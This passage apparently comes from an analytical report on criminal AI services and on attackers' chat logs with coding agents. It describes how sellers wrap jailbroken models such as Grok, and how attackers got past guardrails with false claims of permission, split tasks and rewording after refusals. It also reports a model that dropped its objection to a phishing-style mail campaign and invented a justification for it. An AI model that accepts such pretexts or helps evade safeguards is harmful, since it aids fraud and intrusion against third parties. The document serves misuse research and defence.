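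*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of the early market. Its title is the researchers' term for malicious services built on language models. They searched nine underground markets and forums with 145 AI-related keywords and collected 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023. Only 25 of the listings, from 11 sellers, advertised such services, and they covered 14 services in total. The study's headline count of 212 combines these 14 with 198 projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate websites where anyone can publish a chatbot.

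Prices ranged from 78 cents for 50 messages to $199 a month and did not reflect quality. BadGPT, at $120 a month, wrote worse malicious code than Evil-GPT, which cost $10.

The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services and worked out how they were built by reading source code and watching network traffic. They were still unsure about three services, so they trained a classifier to recognise the output of each candidate model. Two of the nine were only jailbreak prompts. Six ran on OpenAI models and one on an altered version of Meta's Llama 2. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT used no jailbreak and forwarded requests to two older OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, which refused so few requests that Lin and colleagues class them as uncensored.

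EscapeGPT used a jailbreak that closely resembled one posted publicly on the JailbreakChat website. Free public prompts generally produced much the same malicious output as the paid services. Customers mostly paid for convenience, or because they didn't know they could get the same thing for free.

Buyers often received nothing. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never got access to any of them, and forum users reported the same problem with the first two. They also traced 84 payments, worth $28,325, to two cryptocurrency addresses linked to WormGPT. That is the best revenue figure available for the early market, but it is a poor measure of use, since some of the buyers presumably received nothing. The 27 Bitcoin payments averaged nearly $1,000, so a few people buying private copies may account for much of the total. The payments continued until September 12,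 five weeks after WormGPT's makers announced its closure, so either the makers kept taking money or the addresses belonged to someone else using its name.

The services that did arrive performed poorly. Of the 50 programs they wrote to exploit two known software flaws, 22 compiled and none worked. Seven of 39 programs succeeded against deliberately vulnerable software on a training site. In a test, 83 people recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails that people had written before ChatGPT. Lin and colleagues found no match for the services' output in collections of real phishing and malware. This is only weak evidence that criminals weren't using the services, because a language model rarely writes the same thing twice and the phishing collection had only 71 emails.

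OpenAI retired both Davinci models on January 4, 2024, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. By March, only four of the nine services still ran, but 24 of the 25 advertisements were still online, so counting advertisements would have greatly overstated how many services were working.

### WormGPT's successors and Storm-2139

Sellers kept using the name "WormGPT" after the original product ended. According to CyberScoop, they usually build their versions from open-source models and other tools. Simonovich, who works for the security company Cato Networks, got access to two that sellers had advertised on BreachForums in October 2024 and February 2025. Customers used both through the messaging app Telegram, and both wrote phishing emails and password-stealing scripts on request.

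He jailbroke them to find out which models they ran on. The newer service's output identified the model as Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), and revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator sends with every request. These instructed Grok to play a character without rules. A few days later, the operator had added an instruction to keep the prompt secret. The older service's system prompt included an instruction not to answer like "the standard Mixtral model", and its output also included technical details that match Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

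Chatbots often misidentify the model they run on, and an operator can instruct them to give a false answer. The Mixtral finding is better supported than the Grok finding, because an operator has little reason to mention Mixtral in a hidden instruction unless the service runs on it. The Grok finding depends more on the chatbot's own answers about which model it is.

Other sellers steal access to AI services. In December 2024, Microsoft filed a lawsuit in Virginia against ten unidentified people over a network it calls Storm-2139, and in 2025 it named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The network got in with login details that Microsoft's customers had left publicly accessible. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into three groups. "Creators" wrote tools for getting around the guardrails of AI services, including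 the version of OpenAI's models that Microsoft hosts. "Providers" adapted the tools and sold them in several price tiers, and "users" made the forbidden content, mostly non-consensual sexual images of celebrities.

These are a plaintiff's allegations, but the case includes evidence that customers got what they paid for, which reports on criminal AI usually lack. It also shows a company going to court where a patch would not have been enough. A judge let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on, and members soon began blaming one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. According to one email, a single relay for stolen access had more than 3,500 users, though the writer may have been a rival with reason to exaggerate.

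### Kriminal

By 2026, one such service, Kriminal, was advertising on the open web and appearing in Google's search results. It has five plans, from free to $99 a month, and takes cryptocurrency. It sells messages at ten cents each, reports on named people for 55 to 90 cents, and a mode for writing exploits. On a crime forum, its makers insisted that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API".

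*How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, a report by ThreatDown, the business arm of the antivirus company Malwarebytes, shows that the criminal AI service Kriminal runs mainly on xAI's Grok. The main evidence is code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor's browser, which includes a list of suppliers with links to the pages where the operators top up their credit. xAI is listed as the "primary inference engine for all chat and agent runs". A second supplier, OpenRouter, provides models from Mistral and Meta for special tasks.

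The list of models in the code is much stronger evidence than a chatbot's description of itself. The operators had publicly denied using another company's model, so they had no reason to plant a list that contradicted them. The list does not show which model answered any given request, because Kriminal's servers handle requests out of sight. ThreatDown also asked the chatbot which model it was, and it replied that it was Grok 4. In addition, ThreatDown obtained a system prompt telling the model to drop its restrictions. The company rightly treats both the reply and the prompt as only suggestive. The code lists versions of Grok 3, so either the operators had upgraded without updating the list or the chatbot was wrong about the version.

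The evidence about Claude is weaker. Kriminal offers Claude for long documents at 15 cents a message, but the code doesn't show how the operators get access, and ThreatDown doesn't report testing whether customers reach Claude.

The models listed for Kriminal were more than a year old, and SpaceXAI had already released Grok 4.5, so ThreatDown overstates the service by presenting it as frontier AI for the price of a Netflix subscription. The service also looks small. Its homepage claimed over 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. At ten cents each, those messages would have cost $1,840 in total. If every user had bought the cheapest paid plan, together they would have been paying nearly $30,000 a month for 460,000 messages and using a tiny part of that allowance. Most users were probably trying the free version, if the homepage's count was real.

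Kriminal breaks Grok's rules, which forbid jailbreaking and reselling the model's answers. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reports that neither SpaceXAI nor Anthropic had said whether it had acted against the accounts. ThreatDown argues that services like this are hard to remove because a dozen legitimate companies each see only a small part of the operation. But if every chat goes through Grok, SpaceXAI could stop them all by closing one account, at least until the operators opened another or switched models.

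### Trim's route from tutorial to product

Cato Networks followed one seller who went from giving away a guide to selling a product. In *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, Maor (2026) reports that someone calling himself Trim joined a Russian-language crime forum on March 13, 2026, with a guide to getting malware out of Claude Opus. The guide described six techniques, including giving false professional reasons for a request and ways to retry after a refusal. Trim wrote that his income depended on these techniques and that he was sharing them to earn the forum's trust.

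On June 21 he came back with AI Pentest Checker, which scans a website for weaknesses and produces a report in under ten minutes. By his account, it uses Claude Opus 4.8 to follow up the most serious findings and GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, to write up how to exploit them. That is 100 days from tutorial to product. (Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* dates the first post to March 31, which would make it 82.)

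The link between the method and the product rests on Trim's own claims. Both were posted under the same forum name, and the second post describes Claude's role in the tool. Maor reports no test of the tool and no confirmation from Anthropic. His description of it as "commercially deployed" also goes further than the evidence, because it is unclear whether anyone had paid for it. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and was looking for partners to help him make money.

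It is also hard to say how much the bypass adds. The product includes 14 ordinary scanning programs that need no AI and that professional testers use every day. The bypass apparently did not always work, since Trim's guide recommended other models for when Claude kept refusing. One was a copy of GLM-5 with its refusals removed, on a server rented for $3 an hour.

Trim wrote that his instructions to Claude came from a leaked system prompt for Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. Maor considers the leak enormously significant, arguing that the system prompt is the main source of the model's restrictions. This is doubtful because Anthropic relies on refusal training and separate classifiers, which remain in place after a system prompt leaks. The leak may still help an attacker guess which requests will be blocked.

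Trim's guide sent readers to a Telegram reseller who sold keys for Claude at $4. A key is a code that lets a program use a model and charges the use to the account the key belongs to.

### The arithmetic of resale

Resellers can spread the cost of finding a jailbreak over many customers. FAR.AI puts the minimum cost for the best-defended models at $14,000, which comes to $14 each for 1,000 buyers.

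But the seller has to reach those buyers before the developer blocks the jailbreak. If C is the cost of the search, r the number of new buyers per day and T the number of days the jailbreak works, then

search cost per buyer = C / (r × T)

A seller who attracts ten buyers a day needs 100 days to reach 1,000. If the developer blocks the jailbreak after a week, only 70 people have bought it, and each must pay $200 to cover the search. An established service with 1,000 subscribers starts from a better position, but has to pay for another search whenever a jailbreak stops working. The table shows both cases, with $14,000 per search and a 30-day month:

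| Jailbreak works for | Buyers reached at ten a day | Search cost per buyer | Monthly cost per subscriber, with 1,000 subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 1,000 | $14 | $4 |
| 30 days | 300 | $47 | $14 |
| 7 days | 70 | $200 | $60 |
| 1 day | 10 | $1,400 | $420 |

Hughes and colleagues found that jailbreaks on forums usually last no more than a week. If a seller's jailbreaks last no longer than that, the seller would have to charge at least $60 a month just to cover the search for new ones. But Kriminal's cheapest paid plan costs $12.99, and a rival, MessiahGPT, advertises for $8, according to *ChatGPT для плохих парней* (Antipov, 2026). Services at these prices can't be paying for expensive searches unless they have far more customers than anyone has documented.

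They don't need to, because they can use models with weaker defenses. FAR.AI estimated a cost of $206 for hacking with Grok 4.5. Split among 1,000 buyers, that is 21 cents each, and even a new search every week would cost each buyer less than a dollar a month. A prompt copied from a forum is free. This is probably why two of these cases involve Grok, and it means quick patching hurts resellers of well-defended models far more than other resellers.

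Account bans add a different cost, which grows with use. Suppose 1,000 subscribers each send 200 messages a month, the allowance on Kriminal's cheapest paid plan, and the seller replaces banned accounts with $4 keys like the ones Trim recommended. If the developer bans each account after 1,000 messages, the seller needs 200 keys a month, which cost 80 cents per subscriber. If the ban comes after 100 messages, the cost is $8 per subscriber, the same as MessiahGPT's price. If identity checks also raise the price of an account to $50, the cost is $100 per subscriber. Bans therefore do little while replacement accounts are cheap and last a long time, but quick bans combined with expensive accounts could make a low-priced service unprofitable.

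The supply of accounts is the weak point in this defence. Trend Micro, a security company, describes an operation that kept its costs close to zero by rotating through stolen keys. When a key is stolen, the real account holder pays for the criminals' messages. Sophos found sellers on underground markets offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that sellers of a service called Poison Claude advertised that its low prices came from free credits, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud business gives to new accounts.

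Selling to more people also makes a jailbreak easier for the developer to detect. Kriminal adds the same block of text to every request, so a developer that identifies one customer's message can search its logs for all the others. A careful criminal who keeps a jailbreak private might use it for months, while a seller with 1,000 customers sends the developer thousands of examples. The calculation of $14 per person treats the number of buyers and the life of the jailbreak as independent, but having more buyers probably shortens the jailbreak's life.

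### How large and how useful the market is

Nobody has a reliable count of customers. The Telegram channel for the Mixtral version of WormGPT had about 7,500 members, but members did not necessarily buy access. The other figures come from Kriminal's homepage and an anonymous email about Storm-2139.

Most of the reporting comes from companies that sell security products. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes a market of growing "sophistication and commercial maturity", and ThreatDown's article on Kriminal ends with an advertisement that tells readers they have six months to prepare. Such companies have real access to criminal forums and have done useful investigations, as in the Kriminal case, but they also have a reason to repeat criminal sellers' claims without much scepticism. ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", and 22 million downloads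 of them in 30 days. Altered models are therefore easy to get, but these figures, like Villager's downloads, are not a count of criminal users, and many people want an uncensored model for fiction or role play.

Some security vendors make more restrained claims. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine work such as drafting phishing messages, and have adopted autonomous hacking systems less than expected. Hughes and colleagues, who have no commercial interest in the threat, are the most sceptical. In many of the reviews they read, reviewers said the criminal AI tools were not particularly useful. Enthusiastic users posted conversations as proof that the tools worked, but these mostly covered crime in very general terms.

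Some sellers still defraud their customers. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) reported on December 1 that sellers on the dark web were passing off ordinary models as special hacking AI. Experts told the newspaper that buyers were overpaying for normal, safe models, which presumably still refuse criminal requests. Even a service that delivers what it advertises carries a risk that a free model on one's own computer does not. The operator of Poison Claude can read every customer's prompts, so a customer who uses it to plan a fraud reveals the plan to another criminal.

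Still, people keep paying for these services, and stronger guardrails may be one reason. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos found a subscription service called Luciferus marketed as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude. That could appeal to customers whose jailbreak prompts stop working after a week.

The poor results from 2023 no longer reliably show what customers get, because Lin and colleagues tested services built on GPT-3.5 and older models, and a wrapper improves whenever its operator switches to a better model. The reports on Kriminal and Trim include no comparable test of whether the code works or the phishing emails fool anyone. Buying a month's access to each service and repeating the 2023 tests would cost a few hundred dollars.

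## What attackers' own chat logs show

Criminals' conversations with an AI model are a much better guide to what they do with it than sellers' advertisements, because the conversations contain the requests, the refusals and the results. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, published in August 2026, describes conversations that attackers left on machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Most of the attackers got past the guardrails, usually by claiming to have permission.

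### How the logs arise

Programs like Claude Code run on the user's computer or server and send requests to a model in a data centre. They save a record of each session on the user's machine, including the prompts and the commands the model ran. Some users also write files of standing instructions, which the program reads in every new session. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026) that his team found such files after attackers accidentally exposed them online.

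Chat logs show what someone typed but are poor evidence of who they were. If an attacker falsely tells the model that they own a server, the log contains the same false claim. Talos therefore had trouble telling some criminals from hired testers.

The collection also over-represents careless attackers, since those who delete their files don't appear in it. Talos gives no count of attackers, sessions or refusals, so nobody can turn "most" into a success rate. Failures are also harder to find. Suppose 100 people ask a model for help with a crime, 90 give up after a refusal, and ten get past the guardrails and build something. The ten will have servers full of tools and stolen data that a researcher might find, while the 90 will have left a few lines on a laptop. A researcher who finds three of the servers will see a successful bypass every time, although 90% of the people failed.

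Cisco sells security products, so it has a reason to exaggerate the threat, but many details in its case studies make the attackers look inept. Attackers also look inept in another research group's logs.

### Claims of permission

Talos found that many attackers simply told the model they owned the target. Others described the work as a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag competition, in which players break into practice systems set up for the event. In many cases, these claims were enough to get the model to help. Talos found no elaborate encodings or anything like the automated searches researchers use.

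Some attackers split a job into harmless-looking parts and spread them across several sessions and files. A guardrail that examines one request at a time may not detect the whole plan. The operators of the Hephaestus toolkit did this most thoroughly. They gave each AI agent one narrow task in neutral language, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had resisted.

A few attackers used their standing instructions to claim they had permission. One, who was building a chatbot to cheat people out of cryptocurrency, wrote there that all targets had prior approval, so every later session began with that false claim.

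Attackers can learn these pretexts by trial and error. Google describes an attacker who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system and got a refusal. The attacker then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag exercise, received useful information and kept using the pretext for several weeks. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* adds that the attacker had links to China and got advice on phishing and web shells, small programs that let an outsider control a web server.

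The second large set of logs comes from a single attacker. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that the owner of a hacked server found AI agents on it, saved the intruder's working directory and gave it to the researchers. The directory held more than 1,000 sessions and evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies. The attacker used Claude for almost all the hacking, often with orders as vague as "recon this", according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The attacker presented everything as authorised testing or security research. Claude Opus 4.5 produced nine policy violations and Codex one, and rewording the request got past most of them.

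Ten violations in 1,000 sessions is about 1%, but that isn't the share of criminal requests that the guardrails stopped. One session can contain many requests, and a model may decline in ordinary words without producing a formal violation. The total may also include a software developer's harmless sessions, which were still in the folders of the Claude installation that the attacker had copied from the developer.

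Most of the violations occurred when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data, which a hired tester has no reason to ask. The attacker still eventually got a list of options, including extortion and selling access to the victims' networks. The logs contain no evidence that any of these earned money.

Some attackers prepare more carefully. A small group that broke into at least nine Mexican government agencies used a jailbreak of about 1,000 lines, according to daily.dev's *Cyberattack on Mexico's government agencies highlight AI threat*.

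Attackers often get past a model's guardrails with one false sentence, yet AISI's experts needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5. This is partly because AISI was looking for a universal jailbreak, while an attacker needs help only with the next step of one job, and many of those steps are also ordinary security work.

The attackers were also using less protected models. OALABS notes that its attacker's models were at least one generation behind the best ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases up to August, found malicious hacking with its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none with Fable or Mythos, which have stronger guardrails against it. Attackers therefore did all the damage in that report without the best-defended models. The lack of cases on Fable and Mythos is encouraging, but Anthropic can only count the misuse it detects, and Fable 5 had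 been out for less than three months, including almost three weeks offline.

### The same request from a tester and a thief

Talos also found the files of someone who appears to be a legitimate researcher. The files listed which of a company's systems the researcher could and could not test, and how much the company paid for each class of flaw, from $100 to $1,600. The model helped document more than 40 findings. A criminal could write an equally detailed file about a company that had not given permission.

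Models sometimes refused. A junior security tester in Brazil, some of whose work looked legitimate, asked for help in 64 sessions. The model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and it refused to make a fake form for collecting employees' passwords. In other sessions, it helped with attacks on passwords once the tester briefly claimed to own the site or server. One log contains about 1.9 million attempted passwords, none of which worked.

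Asking for proof doesn't help much if the model will accept a repeated claim instead. When another user, apparently a novice, wanted to test a company's systems, the model asked for a link to a bug-bounty programme or a written agreement. At times, the user got further just by repeating that it was a bug bounty. In *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Biasini told IT Brew that it was "really tough" to see how companies could support legitimate security research while keeping criminals out.

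Developers can check the person instead of the request. Anthropic now sends some of the riskier security work through a programme for verified defenders (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). This makes lying harder, but it gives attackers a reason to steal a verified tester's account. A stolen login might come with the tester's permissions, unless the developer notices that the account is behaving differently. OALABS's attacker was already working from a stolen copy of Claude and had several others in storage. Axios reports that some of the attackers in the Talos study also appeared to be using companies' compromised AI accounts.

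### A novice with 2,000 televisions

One attacker in the Talos study, who seemed to understand little about programming, wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. The attacker claimed to be testing a home network's protection. After responding with some questions about the target, the model generated the software.

The attacker soon complained that bots, hijacked devices that take orders from a central server, weren't connecting properly. Many of these devices turned out to be Android TVs, and the model began to object, probably because so many were appearing. The attacker insisted that they were only virtual machines (simulated computers) for producing realistic traffic, but the model kept objecting. By then it had already delivered a basic version of the tool.

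Talos estimates that the attacker controlled nearly 2,000 TVs. It is unclear how much the model contributed. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the attacker eventually controlled them, which could mean the new software captured them, but Talos says the attacker seemed to control them already. Talos doesn't explain how the TVs became infected, and it reports no attack on a victim.

The refusal came late but still stalled the attacker, who had to persuade the model to fix every fault in the unfinished code. An experienced programmer could have repaired the code by hand. When an attacker depends on the model this much, a guardrail that misses the first request can still block one of the many that follow.

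This protection disappears if the beginner switches to a model without guardrails. Another attacker in the study, a Spanish speaker, spent a long time trying to persuade a guarded model to look for flaws in small applications that run inside the messaging app Telegram. The attacker then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the resulting system copied an application's database containing records of more than 1,300 users.

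### A mail system that kept breaking

Another operator knew a lot about bulk email but much less about programming. The operator had tens of millions of email addresses, many old, and wanted to find out which still worked. The operator planned to send each address a message that looked like a routine update from a social site called Tubely. Any address that accepted the message would become more valuable for later campaigns.

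The operator asked the model whether this was legal. It replied that a company cleaning its own mailing list was different from one writing to strangers, and that many of the recipients, such as customers of the online grocer BigBasket, had never signed up to Tubely. It called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator argued about the law, the model conceded the general point but kept its main objection.

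The operator then claimed that Tubely had once had about 50 million users, and the model reversed its position. It accepted that the recipients were Tubely users and concluded that no ethical problem remained. It also suggested that "BigBasket" and the other names were only labels staff had given to batches of Tubely's own data. The operator had never said this, and had elsewhere described the lists as separate audiences.

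Public information would have cast doubt on the claim. Between 2009 and 2011, people complained online that Tubely asked new users for their email passwords and then sent invitations to everyone in their address books. Talos links the old site and the 2026 operation to the same person.

The model did most of the engineering. The operator often typed only a few words and expected the model to inspect the server, choose a method, make the changes and check the result. The finished system sent mail, but the digital signatures that help email providers recognise genuine senders failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to restrict the messages. The system also queued far more mail than it could deliver and often reported implausible statistics, such as that all 2,050 messages in a batch had arrived. The model spent much of the conversation repairing faults that its earlier changes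 had caused.

The operator noticed many of these errors because they knew how a mail system should behave. Talos rates the operator as intermediate to advanced at running mail systems, but novice to intermediate at software development. The React2Shell operator had a similar mix of skills. In both cases, AI did the programming for someone who already knew what they wanted to build and could tell when it wasn't working.

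### Company reports on more skilled attackers

AI companies can study attackers through the accounts they ban, and the cases they publish cover a wider range of skill. In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortion campaign in which criminals used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services (HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*). It also described someone who sold ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and who could not have written it without AI. Anthropic said such work would previously have required years of training.

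That seller's case is some of the better evidence that AI lets people commit crimes they otherwise couldn't. But would-be extortionists could already buy or rent ransomware, so the seller may have mostly taken customers from existing suppliers. The sales would matter more if the new ransomware were cheap or easy enough to attract buyers who had never used any.

A month later, Anthropic detected a campaign by what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Guru and colleagues found that it used a similar range of techniques to dozens of attackers they rated as medium risk. The group stood out because it had connected Claude to existing hacking tools and let Claude run them, choose the next step and continue with little human help.

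Skilled criminals also benefit from AI. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google believes AI helped create the exploit, and it had not found such a case before. The flaw let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check. Google suspects AI because the code contained long, textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the AI had apparently made up. It doesn't think the criminals used Gemini. They planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first.

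Anthropic's September 2026 report makes the boldest claim about how much skill attackers need, that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". One of its main examples is a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) who apparently worked alone. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media companies, and broke into at least 14. They ran the campaign for a month using stolen access to Claude, which helped them exploit an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and build a search engine for exposing supporters of a political movement.

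This is strong evidence that one person can now do work that used to take a team. It doesn't show that the person was a beginner, because Anthropic doesn't say what the hacktivist could do before using Claude. The report also describes a Chinese espionage group that included two undergraduates. One of the group's automated systems identified more than a dozen possible flaws in network devices in one month, all previously unknown. But the students may not have been beginners either, since both were taking computing courses and one had been an intern at a security company. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable cases, not typical ones.

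### Whether skill still matters

Guru and colleagues studied a larger group, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest.

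This is compatible with Talos's finding that an attacker's skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI, because the risk score measures how worrying the misuse is, not whether an attack will succeed. A beginner and an expert can both get high scores for asking Claude to search a hacked network for passwords, but the expert is more likely to notice when the results are wrong and to know what to do with them when they are right.

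The choice of accounts may also make the link between skill and risk look weaker than it is. Anthropic may notice some people because they are skilled and others because their requests are alarming, so unskilled people with unremarkable requests would be missing from the data. Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise from 33% to 56%.

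Forum users mostly agree with Talos. Hughes and colleagues found that experienced members considered AI useful only to people who knew what to ask for and could find the faulty part of a program. Beginners got little from writing their own attack code with AI, because they could already download or buy working scripts. Use of Claude for programming grew quickly on the forums in 2026, and so did complaints from newcomers who couldn't produce anything useful with it. Other members announced projects they had finished with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from them.

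Opportunistic attackers often find other obstacles harder than the guardrail. The denial-of-service novice got past it with a story about a home network but couldn't maintain the tool, and OALABS's attacker got into 14 companies but showed no sign of having made money. Stronger guardrails could still stop such people before they have a basic tool or a copy of someone's data.

### New criminals or busier ones

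Easy bypass could draw new people into crime, help existing criminals do more, or mainly help experts. The published cases best support the idea that it helps existing criminals, especially those who know how to run an operation but can't program well. The mail operator and the React2Shell operator are the clearest examples, though the mail operator may have been more of a spammer than a thief.

The evidence that AI is creating new criminals is weaker. The attacker OALABS described needed little skill for the break-ins, but had apparently taken over other people's Claude installations regularly, which suggests some earlier hacking experience. The novice with the Android TVs may have already controlled them before asking for help. The ransomware seller is a better example, but one case doesn't show how common such people are.

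Experts probably gain the most per person. Axios reports that skilled hackers in the Talos study benefited from automating the search for unknown flaws, while novices struggled to get beyond making tools. But there are far fewer experts than beginners, so experts may not cause most of the additional crime.

Finding AI tools in a criminal's files also doesn't prove that AI made the crime possible. The clearest evidence of income in the Talos study comes from a Turkish-speaking attacker who mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The attacker got in by trying weak and default passwords, had up to 582 machines working at once, and received payments. AI assistants were in use across the attacker's servers, but no recovered conversation connects them to the mining software.

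A rise in the number of victims would not settle the question either. In this invented example, there are 900 beginners and 100 experts at the start, and the number of victims later grows by half for three different reasons:

| | Beginners | Victims per beginner | Experts | Victims per expert | Total victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 900 | 1 | 100 | 11 | 2,000 |
| New people join | 1,900 | 1 | 100 | 11 | 3,000 |
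| Everyone does more | 900 | 1.5 | 100 | 16.5 | 3,000 |
| Only experts do more | 900 | 1 | 100 | 21 | 3,000 |

To tell the last three rows apart, investigators would have to work out which attacks came from the same person or group, for example by looking for shared servers or payment addresses, and whether the attackers had committed similar crimes before. If new people were joining, the police should find more first-time offenders, each with about as many victims as beginners had before. If existing criminals were doing more, victims per known attacker should rise at every skill level. If experts benefited most, the increase should come from a few groups.

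A company that loses data usually can't tell whether the thief used AI, let alone whether the thief had to bypass a guardrail. AI developers have the conversations but often don't know whether the attack worked. Combining victims' and developers' records would help. Anthropic has contributed some results from its 832 accounts to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, but a selected group of banned accounts can't show how many breaches AI caused.

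An experiment could separate the effect of AI from the effect of guardrails. Researchers could ask beginners to break into a practice network, giving one group a guarded model, a second group the same model without guardrails, and a third only a search engine and public hacking tools. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the guardrails hold beginners back, and comparing the second and third would show how much AI adds to what beginners can already find online. The test would not measure the effects of fear of arrest or the difficulty of making money from a break-in, both of which keep some people out of crime.

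When a developer starts blocking a type of attack, investigators could also check whether real attacks of that type become less common, and whether the drop is larger among attackers with little skill. They would need to follow the same attackers across several models, because a drop on one service may only mean that people have moved to another.
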